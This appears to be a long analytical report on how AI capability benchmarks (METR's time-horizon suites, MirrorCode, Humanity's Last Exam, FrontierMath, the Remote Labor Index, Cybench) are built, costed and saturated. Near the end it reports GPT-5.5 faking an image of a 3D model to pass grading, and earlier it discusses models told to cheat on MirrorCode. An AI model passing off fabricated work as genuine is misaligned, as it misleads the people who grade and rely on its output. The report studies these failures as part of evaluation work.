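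Cotra gave up the forecast in March largely because of Opus 4.6's results on long tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR rated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She also thought her colleagues at METR might struggle to write tasks that could measure the horizon of over 100 hours she now expected.

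In April, Lee relied on the slower trend and didn't expect models to reach a 40-hour horizon until 2027, but they reached it in November. A team that planned for Cotra's central guess in January would have aimed too low, though the top of her range was roughly right.

One model release raised Cotra's central guess about fourfold in seven weeks. Test builders can't easily revise their plans that fast, so they have more reason than most forecasters to plan for the high end of the range.

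### Are the tasks realistic?

Critics object that the suite's tasks are tidier than real work, and Kwa and colleagues largely agree. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, and mostly take place in an environment that doesn't change unless the model changes it. To see whether this mattered, they scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work messy. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

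METR also tried a few real problems from its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A 12-hour horizon should therefore be read as 12 hours of work for a capable newcomer, which an experienced employee might finish in an hour or two.

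Other software benchmarks show similar exponential trends, but a critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, doubts that this adds much support. Many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and the critic says that leading developers fine-tune their models aggressively for all of them. METR's private tasks partly address this, and most models' horizons change by only 5% to 10% when METR leaves out the public tasks. But developers can train on similar tasks without seeing METR's, and Kwa accepts in a note that any task a program can grade could also serve as training material. The horizons may well overstate how models do at ordinary office work. When the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, overestimating is safer than underestimating, provided developers don't train models even more heavily for the dangerous task.

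### Are the human times accurate?

The human times are noisy, and more so for long tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual baselines fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks are rated too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. When METR tried to adjust for the noise, its horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

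By contrast, ErnestScribbler found in November that accounting for failed baselines raises horizons by 28% to 47%. These two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much, so if the measured horizon is 12 hours, the true one could plausibly be seven or 17.

The doubling time is more reliable because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the growth rate. As Kwa points out, the suite's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or roughly 13 doublings. If METR overstates human times for the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, correcting this would remove one of the 13 doublings and lengthen the doubling time by about 8%. This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, in which doubling times barely changed.

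The argument is weaker for recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6, released about a year later, had one of 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If METR had overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the true number would be 2.6 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the concern that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could change.

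Nguyen and Fithian tested a different part of the method in October. METR's model assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve, which predicted the results of held-out tasks better. This substantially changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some outside METR's intervals, but made little difference for the strongest models. They also estimated each model's overall ability directly. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's chart seems to track ability well even where its values in minutes are wrong. They did not test the doubling time, so ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is the more direct evidence for that.

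Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four plausible growth curves to the results from the January suite. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates of past growth, but their forecasts of future growth, which test builders have to plan for, differed widely.

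## Building tasks that take experts up to 200 hours

When METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, it was already working on two projects to measure longer work. One was MirrorCode, a benchmark of large programming projects that METR funded and built with Epoch AI. The other was its own new suite, TH2, whose longest tasks would take an expert about 200 hours. Both contain tasks that the best models still fail. But METR and Epoch AI timed almost nobody on them, so they had to estimate the difficulty of nearly all the long tasks.

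### Rewriting a program without seeing its code

A long task normally takes a long time to write, because someone has to invent the project, describe it fully and write a program to score the result. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* avoids this by starting from existing software. The model receives a program's documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It must then write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way. The paper describes 25 of these target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages.

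The original program gives the right answer for any input, so nobody has to grade the work. Epoch AI runs each new program on hundreds to thousands of test cases and counts the task as solved only if every output is identical to the original's. The model can check its code against most of these cases, but an average of 34% are hidden from it, so it can't pass by storing a table of known answers. Scoring happens in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the model can't secretly call it. When Epoch AI explicitly told models to cheat, none succeeded.

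Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who did most of the technical work, said on an Epoch AI podcast that he wanted a type of task he could keep making harder without changing the setup. The simplest programs have ten to a hundred lines of code, and the largest he had ready when he spoke had about 100,000. The Linux kernel, which has tens of millions, would in principle suit the same format. The developers can raise the headroom formula's T, the length of the longest task, by choosing a bigger program. They still have to prepare and check each program, but they don't need a new kind of test.

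### Guessing how long people would need

Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR believe an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours. They think the most complex targets would take months.

Adamczewski acknowledges that these times are guesses with no data behind them. The top of the gotree range is 8.5 times the bottom, or 3.1 doublings. If the best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that is 11 months of progress. Someone planning a test around this task alone would not know whether it suits today's models or those of a year from now.

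If gotree really takes 17 weeks, four timed human attempts would take 2,720 hours, more than the 2,529 hours spent on all the human baselines in METR's first suite. They would establish the length of only one task out of 25. Even at the low end of the range, and at METR's old minimum rate of $50 an hour, one human attempt would cost $4,000, about 16 times as much as the model's run.

### How models scored

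*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results on 10 April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported the full launch in late June. By then Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex tasks. The developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), found that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

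Models therefore had not reached the benchmark's ceiling when it came out, but they were closer to it than Adamczewski had intended. He had expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before he could release them. At the time of the podcast, his best guess was that models with a large enough budget could rewrite anything up to about 100,000 lines, though he was very uncertain.

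Budgets make the remaining failures hard to interpret. One run on a large target lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and seven days per attempt, and the time limit would have stopped that run a little over a third of the way through. Such limits are reasonable for comparing models, but a developer who wanted to rule out a capability would need to know whether the model was stuck or still making progress when it reached the limit.

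The strict pass mark causes a similar problem. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one involving an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, but under its rule they did not solve the task. Partial scores would therefore be more informative than a count of solved tasks for finding out how close a model is to a dangerous ability.

A perfect score on a benchmark can't be used to rule out a dangerous capability, but it can still help describe progress. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues that a benchmark is useful even if models solve all of it on the day it comes out, because people then know what a vague impression of progress amounts to.

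Burnham's practical advice holds up better. He recommends trying one sample task on an existing model before building anything else, and thinks the riskiest projects are those that need six months of infrastructure work before anyone can run a first example. If a model still fails a useful task after half a day of attempts to help it, he thinks a benchmark can be built around that kind of task. Builders of dangerous-capability evaluations have less freedom in choosing tasks, because ruling out a dangerous capability also requires tasks no harder than the dangerous act.

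### Why precise specifications may flatter models

Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite in February. A few months later, its successor nearly perfected a project that would take a person 80 hours by the lowest guess. Capability growth explains some of that gap but probably not all of it, because going from 12 hours to 80 would take almost ten months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

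One likely reason is that a model working on MirrorCode can always check what is left to do. It can run the original program on any input to see the correct output, whereas few programmers ever have a complete working copy of what they are supposed to build. A tool also shows how the model's own code does on the visible tests. A project of several weeks becomes a long series of small repairs, each with an immediate result. Adamczewski thinks this is why models can keep working through many times more text than they can hold in memory at once, summarizing their earlier work as they go.

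METR has suggested the same explanation, and also that developers may already train their models on similar tasks. The guessed times could also be too long. If people could rewrite gotree in a week, for example, the models' results are less surprising. Without baselines, nobody can tell whether this type of task is easy or its times were overestimated.

Memorization may also help models, because the targets are open-source programs they have probably seen in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rewrote several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. It concludes that memorization wasn't the main reason for the results, but can't rule out that it contributed. The risk will grow, since Epoch AI has published 22 of the 25 targets and kept three private.

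These differences made MirrorCode a poor extension of METR's existing suite. Replying to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone at METR wrote that the tasks were less representative of the suite's tasks than METR had hoped. If a model fails many ordinary 20-hour tasks but passes 200-hour rewriting tasks, METR's success curve fits neither group, and the horizon depends on how many of each the evaluators include.

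### METR's new suite

METR needed long tasks of other kinds. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says it had already been building longer tasks, because models could complete many of those in the first suite. Kinniment and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026, so the lead time was at least about a year, although some of the earlier effort may have gone into MirrorCode or the January extension.

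METR chose longer tasks and more open-ended ones for TH2, including some that depend on judgement and bear on whether AI could automate AI research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The open-ended tasks are less like MirrorCode and closer to the ability that worries developers.

Faisal, citing The Information, names GPT-6 Astra among the models that can now finish about a working week of human work. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best models' time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. Their naive extrapolation has models reaching the longest tasks in the suite in July 2027.

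Going from 40 hours to 200 takes log₂(5), or 2.3, doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 8.4 months, which runs from 20 November to the last days of July. The suite will probably stop giving firm upper limits before then. METR called the previous suite unreliable above 16 hours when its longest task took about 30, and the same proportion of 200 hours is about 107. The table applies both the 107-hour and 200-hour limits to the estimated doubling time and to the ends of its interval.

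| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 107 hours | Horizon reaches 200 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 months | February 2027 | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | June 2027 | November 2027 |

METR spent at least a year building a suite that, on the central estimate, will give firm upper limits on the best models for about five months. If its successor also takes a year and has to be ready by July 2027, work on it should have started in July 2026, four months before METR published the current suite. Starting at publication leaves a gap between the two suites at every rate in the table, though the gap is very short at the slowest rate.

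### Estimating difficulty without timing anyone

Only three of the new tasks got formal baselines, so METR had to estimate how long an expert would take on the others. If these estimates are as rough as its earlier ones, a task rated at 200 hours could plausibly take from 50 to 800. Using many tasks partly cancels out independent errors, but not errors that all the estimators share.

Misjudging every task's length by the same factor changes neither the doubling time nor the July date. The date moves only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. If the 40-hour tasks are rated correctly but the 200-hour ones really take 100, models have 1.3 doublings left and reach the top of the suite in mid-April.

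Errors in the time estimates seem likely to change with task length, because people have some experience of estimating a week of programming but much less of estimating five weeks of uninterrupted work on a problem they have never seen. Three baselines are too few to show whether this happens.

### Where models did worse

Models did worse on costlier tasks and on those without fast feedback. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found a similar gap within the company, where its models do worse on real tasks that employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

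The headline horizon is therefore most informative about work in which a model can quickly find out whether it has succeeded. Much dangerous work may be like this; for example, a model can quickly test whether a program breaks into a computer. Research is more mixed, because making a program run faster gives quick feedback, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was the right choice.

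The tasks that models still fail, and that could therefore help rule out a dangerous capability, tend to be ones a program can't score. People have to judge the results, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A developer could cite a model's poor results on them as evidence of safety, but would have little basis for estimating how long those results would stay poor.

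### The price of one attempt

METR offered experts $200 to $350 an hour for baselines, four to seven times the $50 minimum that Lee reported for earlier baselines. At those rates, one 200-hour attempt would cost $40,000 to $70,000. If half of all attempts fail, as they did on the longer tasks in the first suite, each success would cost $80,000 to $140,000 on average.

| Human attempts at 200-hour tasks | At $200 an hour | At $350 an hour |
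| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Four attempts at one task | $160,000 | $280,000 |
| Four attempts at each of ten tasks | $1.6 million | $2.8 million |

The cost in the last row is more than ten times the estimated $126,000 for all the baselines in METR's first suite. That is a lot for a non-profit, but not for the companies whose models it tests. Adamczewski expects spending on benchmarks to rise as the answers become more important, and Burnham suggests measuring that spending as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. By that measure, it would be easy to justify spending $2.8 million to measure how long humans take on ten of the hardest tasks.

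Higher pay doesn't make an expert work faster. A 200-hour attempt takes five weeks of full-time work, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' horizon grows by about 25% in that time. At ten hours a week alongside a job, the attempt takes 20 weeks, and the horizon grows 2.4-fold. Hiring four people at once produces four baselines in the same time as one. Dividing the task among them would be quicker, but METR would then be measuring how long a team takes, and its scale is based on how long one person takes.

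Higher pay also doesn't create more experts. METR's rates work out to $400,000 to $700,000 for a 2,000-hour year, yet it got formal baselines for only three tasks, so low pay is unlikely to be the main obstacle. This is consistent with Lee, who doubts that many experienced people would leave their jobs for such tasks.

### Speeding up the rest of the work

Much of the work on a suite is easier to divide. Adamczewski thinks MirrorCode would have gone much faster with three engineers instead of one, both in adding programs and in building the infrastructure. He is less sure that a team of 20 would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100.

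His distinction between work that people can divide and work that they can't gives a simple formula. If a build has P months of work that n equally sized teams can divide and S months that they can't, it takes S + P/n months. Suppose a 12-month project has nine months of divisible work, such as writing tasks and scoring programs, and three months for a pilot, a five-week baseline and checking the results. Tripling the staff cuts the total to six months, and increasing it tenfold cuts it to 3.9, but no amount of hiring can cut it below three.

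The split in this example is invented, but under other splits too, the first additional engineers save the most time and each later one saves less. If only a few experts will do baselines at any price, hiring engineers would also be a better use of money than offering more for baselines.

AI help could shorten the work further. Adamczewski guessed that language models roughly double his speed, but warned that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham, who oversees a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, sees less benefit there. The slow part is thinking of a suitable problem, and he doesn't think AI systems are very good at that yet.

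### Asking models to design evaluations

METR tested this by having models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Press accounts make the outcome sound like plain failure. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal writes that no model met the standard on work that needs judgement.

METR's own assessment is milder, rating Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This suggests that the best designs were borderline useful, which is consistent with the report that staff found none they would call useful outright but contradicts the claim that no model reached the bar.

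For now, a borderline design probably saves little time, because an expert still has to find its flaws and decide whether it measures anything important. The improvement within one year matters more, because if models become good at designing tasks, the time needed to build tests could start to fall as capabilities rise, relieving some of the pressure on evaluators. That would also require models to choose worthwhile tasks and score open-ended answers well. In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

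Better AI tools have already made expert baselines harder to collect. A baseline requires an expert to work without AI, and some experts are no longer willing to do that, especially for weeks. Extra pay may persuade a few of them. Those who agree may be out of practice at working without AI, so they could take longer than an expert would have a few years ago, which would make the task look harder than it is.

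METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them each eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. At $200 to $350 an hour, each participant's time would cost $1,600 to $2,800, a small fraction of the price of a 200-hour baseline. The design measures how much more one model helps than another but not how long an unaided expert would take, so METR can't use it to place the task on its time-horizon scale.

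## What it costs to have experts write hard questions

Much of the expense of METR's long tasks comes from timing people. The expense of a test made up of questions comes instead from needing one person who knows an answer the best models can't give and another who can confirm it. Three tests illustrate this work. None measures a dangerous capability, but writing hard questions about viruses or network attacks takes most of the same steps.

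*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects and was meant to be the last broad academic exam that AI models would need. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, has hundreds of original research-level mathematics problems, including 50 in Tier 4, the hardest. The Remote Labor Index, also from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Professionals had already finished them, mostly for paying clients.

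### Finding and paying authors

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam. An author only has to know more than a model about one narrow topic. For example, one question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. As models learn more, fewer such topics remain, and organizers have to search more widely for people who know them.

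The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per published question, but at least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions won nothing. The people who wrote those questions worked for co-authorship of the paper, so the labour was worth more than the prize fund. Someone building a secret biology test has less public credit to offer and would probably have to pay more.

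The work went quickly because so many authors could write questions at once. Phan and colleagues screened questions with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and published the exam in January 2025, so collection and review probably took about four months. By comparison, METR needed at least a year for its latest suite.

FrontierMath relied on over 70 mathematicians, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Professors and postdocs wrote its Tier 4 problems, each meant as a short research project. The host of Epoch AI's podcast said that benchmarks like FrontierMath now cost millions of dollars to build.

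### How screening lets mistakes through

Humanity's Last Exam required contributors to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. If the answer was a word or a number, every model had to get it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, because it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went to human review, and 2,500 reached the public set. That is roughly 28 attempts for each published question. If better models could solve half of the questions that now get through, contributors would need twice as many attempts to produce the same number of published questions.

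Screening also raises the share of flawed questions. If the author's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, as happens on MMLU, and the question passes as hard. An ambiguous question also passes if the models choose a reasonable reading that the author didn't intend.

Suppose 5% of submitted questions are flawed in one of these ways, and models match the author's answer on only 5% of the flawed ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 submissions as models improve.

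| Share of sound questions that models solve | Questions that pass screening | Flawed share of those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 523 | 9% |
| 85% | 190 | 25% |
| 95% | 95 | 50% |
| 99% | 57 | 83% |

Authors make the same number of mistakes in every row. The flawed share grows because better models eliminate more of the sound questions and hardly any of the flawed ones. These error rates are invented, but the second row's pass rate is about the same as the 19% of attempted questions that passed the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. Incentives could make the problem worse, since an author who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may end up with one that is unclear rather than hard.

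Screening also lowers the first published scores, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. The model o1, which they used for screening, scored 7.8% on the text-only questions, while o3-mini, which they didn't use, scored 13.4%. o3-mini may have been the better model, but question writers had also deliberately picked questions that o1 got wrong. A low score on freshly screened questions is therefore poor evidence that the screening models lack an ability.

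### Checking the answers

Reviewers have to separate hard questions from flawed ones. Each question that passed screening received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, and organizers or trained experts approved the final set. Reviewers didn't have to verify an author's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After release, the organizers asked the public to report errors and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full.

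Experts disagreed with the official answer to an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the subjects closest to tests for biological weapons, the figure was about 18%. Disagreement doesn't prove an error. The 18% would have been 25% if one expert's dissent had been enough to count a question as disputed. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled the correct answer.

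Thorough checking, with two experts each spending two hours on every one of the 2,500 questions, would cost $500,000 at METR's old minimum of $50 an hour. That is as much as the whole prize fund. The checkers would also have to be almost as specialized as the question writers, and some questions draw on a writer's own experiments, which other people can't easily look up.

GPQA, an older set of science questions, suggests that the effort can be worthwhile. Many experts reviewed each question, and they tried questions from outside their fields to confirm, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. According to Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, GPQA came out at the end of 2023 and lasted about two years before models saturated it, even though much better reasoning models arrived during that time.

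### Keeping the questions secret

Like METR, Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index withhold material from developers. The exam has a private set alongside its public one, and the index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private.

A test is harder to keep secret when an AI developer pays for it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, as *Thinking Machines* recounts, while Epoch AI held back 50 for independent testing. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Anyone who didn't want to rely on that promise could trust only the results on those 50.

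Protecting questions also takes work each time evaluators use them. When Epoch AI tested a system called the AI co-mathematician on Tier 4, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and retrieved the answers themselves so that the system's developers never saw either.

For dangerous subjects, evaluators also have to restrict who writes the questions. Phan and colleagues banned content related to weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator who needs that content can hardly ask the public for it, and has to recruit from the much smaller group of experts who can be trusted with it.

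### Buying finished work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this expense in *Remote Labor Index* by buying work that already existed. They paid 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork $15 to $200 per project, or $41 on average, for the brief, the input files and the finished product. At the average price, the 550 projects they collected this way cost about $22,550. The final set of 240 projects, which includes some from other sources, represents more than 6,000 hours of work originally worth about $144,000. These figures exclude the staff time spent cleaning and checking the projects.

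Clients had already accepted most of the freelancers' work, so Mazeika and colleagues got an independent check for free, and they didn't have to wait for the work to be done. The longest project had taken 450 hours, and at METR's current rates one timed attempt of that length would cost at least $90,000. The drawback is that the freelancers reported their own hours.

Mazeika and colleagues left out a few whole categories, such as content writing, because models could already do many of the projects in them. They didn't screen individual projects against models, so a flawed project was no more likely to be included than a sound one.

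Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the majority decides. To check the grading in the first round, Mazeika and colleagues audited every success and rechecked 50 random projects for work that graders had wrongly failed. They found no wrongly failed work, which puts the rate of such errors below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Evaluators use the same calculation when a model fails every attempt.

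Buying longer projects would not necessarily make the test last longer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take people longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The headroom formula doesn't work for a collection of projects this mixed.

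### How long the tests have lasted

When Humanity's Last Exam came out, o1 had the best score, 8.0%, among models that could attempt every question, including those with images. Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists a score of 74.2% with tools. o1 had no tools, so better models don't account for all of the increase.

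If every disputed answer were wrong, a model that was always right would score about 85%, so only about ten points would be left. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.7% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, so the leading models are still far enough apart to compare. But the exam is already 22 months old, and its useful life may not be much longer than GPQA's two years.

The best FrontierMath score in September 2025 was GPT-5's 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Epoch AI had said that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the AI co-mathematician, with no limit on computation, had solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that weren't public samples, or 48%.

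That score is imprecise because it rests on only 48 problems. If they are a random sample of problems this hard, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 62%. Builders who can afford only a few dozen very hard questions will struggle to distinguish models of similar ability.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for July 2026, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. Better setups account for part of the rise. Models spent an average of $2.34 per project in the first tests, but by mid-2026 they had budgets of $50 to $150 and a second agent that criticized their drafts.

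The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, have doubled about every 2.7 months since release. If that continues, the best score will reach 90% around September 2027, nearly two years after the test came out. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that second-hand projects at $41 each could last about as long as questions that experts wrote specially.

### Will hard questions keep getting more expensive?

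Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that they will. In their model, a score is a system's true quality plus a systematic bias and some random noise. The noise has variance σ²/B², where B is the benchmark's validity, so halving B makes the variance four times as large. Each question adds to B in proportion to

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model solves or every model fails can't distinguish between models. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers have been able to train on the question or tune their models to it.

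As c rises, old questions stop being useful and builders have to write new ones near the new level. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty. Their reason is that very few experts combine deep subject knowledge with an understanding of how models fail and skill at designing tests.

Whether costs rise faster and faster depends on how one measures difficulty. The cost of timing someone on a software task rises linearly with the task's length, but if tasks have to keep up with the longest ones the best models can complete, the cost doubles as often as that length does. Exam questions have no comparable scale of difficulty, so it is hard to test whether their costs rise faster and faster.

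The evidence for scarcity comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. Over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned on average about 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. These figures cover one point in time, so they can't show whether hard questions have become more expensive as models improved. The falling share of questions that pass screening may matter more than wages, since halving that share means experts have to write twice as many questions to get the same number accepted.

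The Remote Labor Index shows that rare experts aren't always needed to build a test on which models initially score near zero. Models were bad at ordinary design and video work, and examples of it were cheap. Testing such work is useful only until models improve at it, and people who build safety tests can't pick whichever weakness is cheapest to test. In the fields they have to cover, models may already match most specialists. Esposito and Zhang's argument is therefore more convincing for safety tests than for benchmarks in general.

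### Who pays for them?

Esposito and Zhang also argue that private builders will spend too little, because everyone benefits from a good test but its builder captures only part of the value. Suppose the first $100,000 spent on a test is worth $500,000 to society, the second $100,000 is worth $250,000, and the third is worth $125,000. All three are worth spending, since each returns more than it costs. A builder who captures 30% of the value would get $150,000, $75,000 and $37,500, and so stops after the first $100,000 because the next would lose money.

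The reasoning is sound if builders capture only part of the value, but nobody has measured how large that part is, and Esposito and Zhang leave the question open. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI points out that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would gain enormously. AI developers also need tests for their own work.

A private funder can get more value from a benchmark than others do. OpenAI, for example, paid for the FrontierMath problems and got access that its competitors didn't have, which made its own results less credible to outsiders. Esposito and Zhang propose public funding and independent management instead. They would keep the questions secret but publish how the builders chose experts, checked for leaks and decided when to retire old questions.

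### What it costs to run a test

Most of the writing is a one-time cost for builders, but evaluators pay to run the test on every new model. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times to measure the models' consistency would cost about $320,000.

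Testing one model on the Remote Labor Index can now cost more than the freelancers' projects did. At the limit of $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, running all 230 projects could cost around $35,000. Human graders also averaged 11.4 minutes per judgement in the first round, so three judgements per project would take about 130 hours per model.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the grading with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge ranked models in roughly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model. Many early failures were obvious at a glance, such as corrupted files or eight-second videos where the client wanted eight minutes, so human grading will probably take longer as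 models improve.

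## Hacking tests: from competition puzzles to simulated networks

Hard exam questions are expensive because someone has to write them for the test, but security specialists already write hard hacking problems for one another to solve in capture-the-flag competitions. Each task is a system with a deliberate security flaw, and a team scores by using the flaw to reach a secret string called the flag. Evaluators began with these puzzles, then moved to simulated company networks and real software as models improved.

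### Cybench and its borrowed difficulty ratings

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. For each task, the model gets a description, some files and a computer with security tools. It then submits a flag, and a program checks whether the flag is correct.

The competitions also supplied the difficulty ratings. For every task, Zhang and colleagues could look up the fastest human team's time, which ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. METR had to time people itself to get comparable ratings for its first suite. Cybench's 27 authors still had to get old competition software running again, write a working solution to prove that each task was possible, and divide tasks into intermediate questions. Because each rating is the time of the fastest of many teams, a typical expert would need longer.

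Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial score, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Models showed more ability on the intermediate questions. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10% of the tasks outright but answered 47% of the intermediate questions.

Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to stay relevant for years, and its range of difficulty made that plausible. The hardest task had taken people 136 times as long as the hardest one that models could solve, a gap of 7.1 doublings. At METR's long-run rate, the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, so they would have needed about four years to close the gap.

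Models took 18 months to reach 100% on Cybench. *Section 3*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), lists scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 100% for Opus 4.6, released the following February. AI World reports that Opus 4.6 needed up to 30 attempts per task to reach that score, and that Anthropic was already calling Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task on every attempt. In that model's system card, as quoted by kenhuangus, Anthropic describes the benchmark as "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models.

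The rise in scores was probably less steep than it looks. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a single attempt of 15 steps, which would have lowered the first scores. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, and the competitions had published detailed solutions that newer models may have seen in training.

Cybench can still measure weaker models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open models, which solved between 17% and 27% of the tasks with ten attempts at each. It concludes that leading models still struggle with professional-level hacking. That is true of those four, but the best models had stopped struggling three months before the report.

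### How fast is hacking ability growing?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of 96 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest puzzles are suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest require at least ten years of experience. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the puzzles and used expert estimates for the rest.

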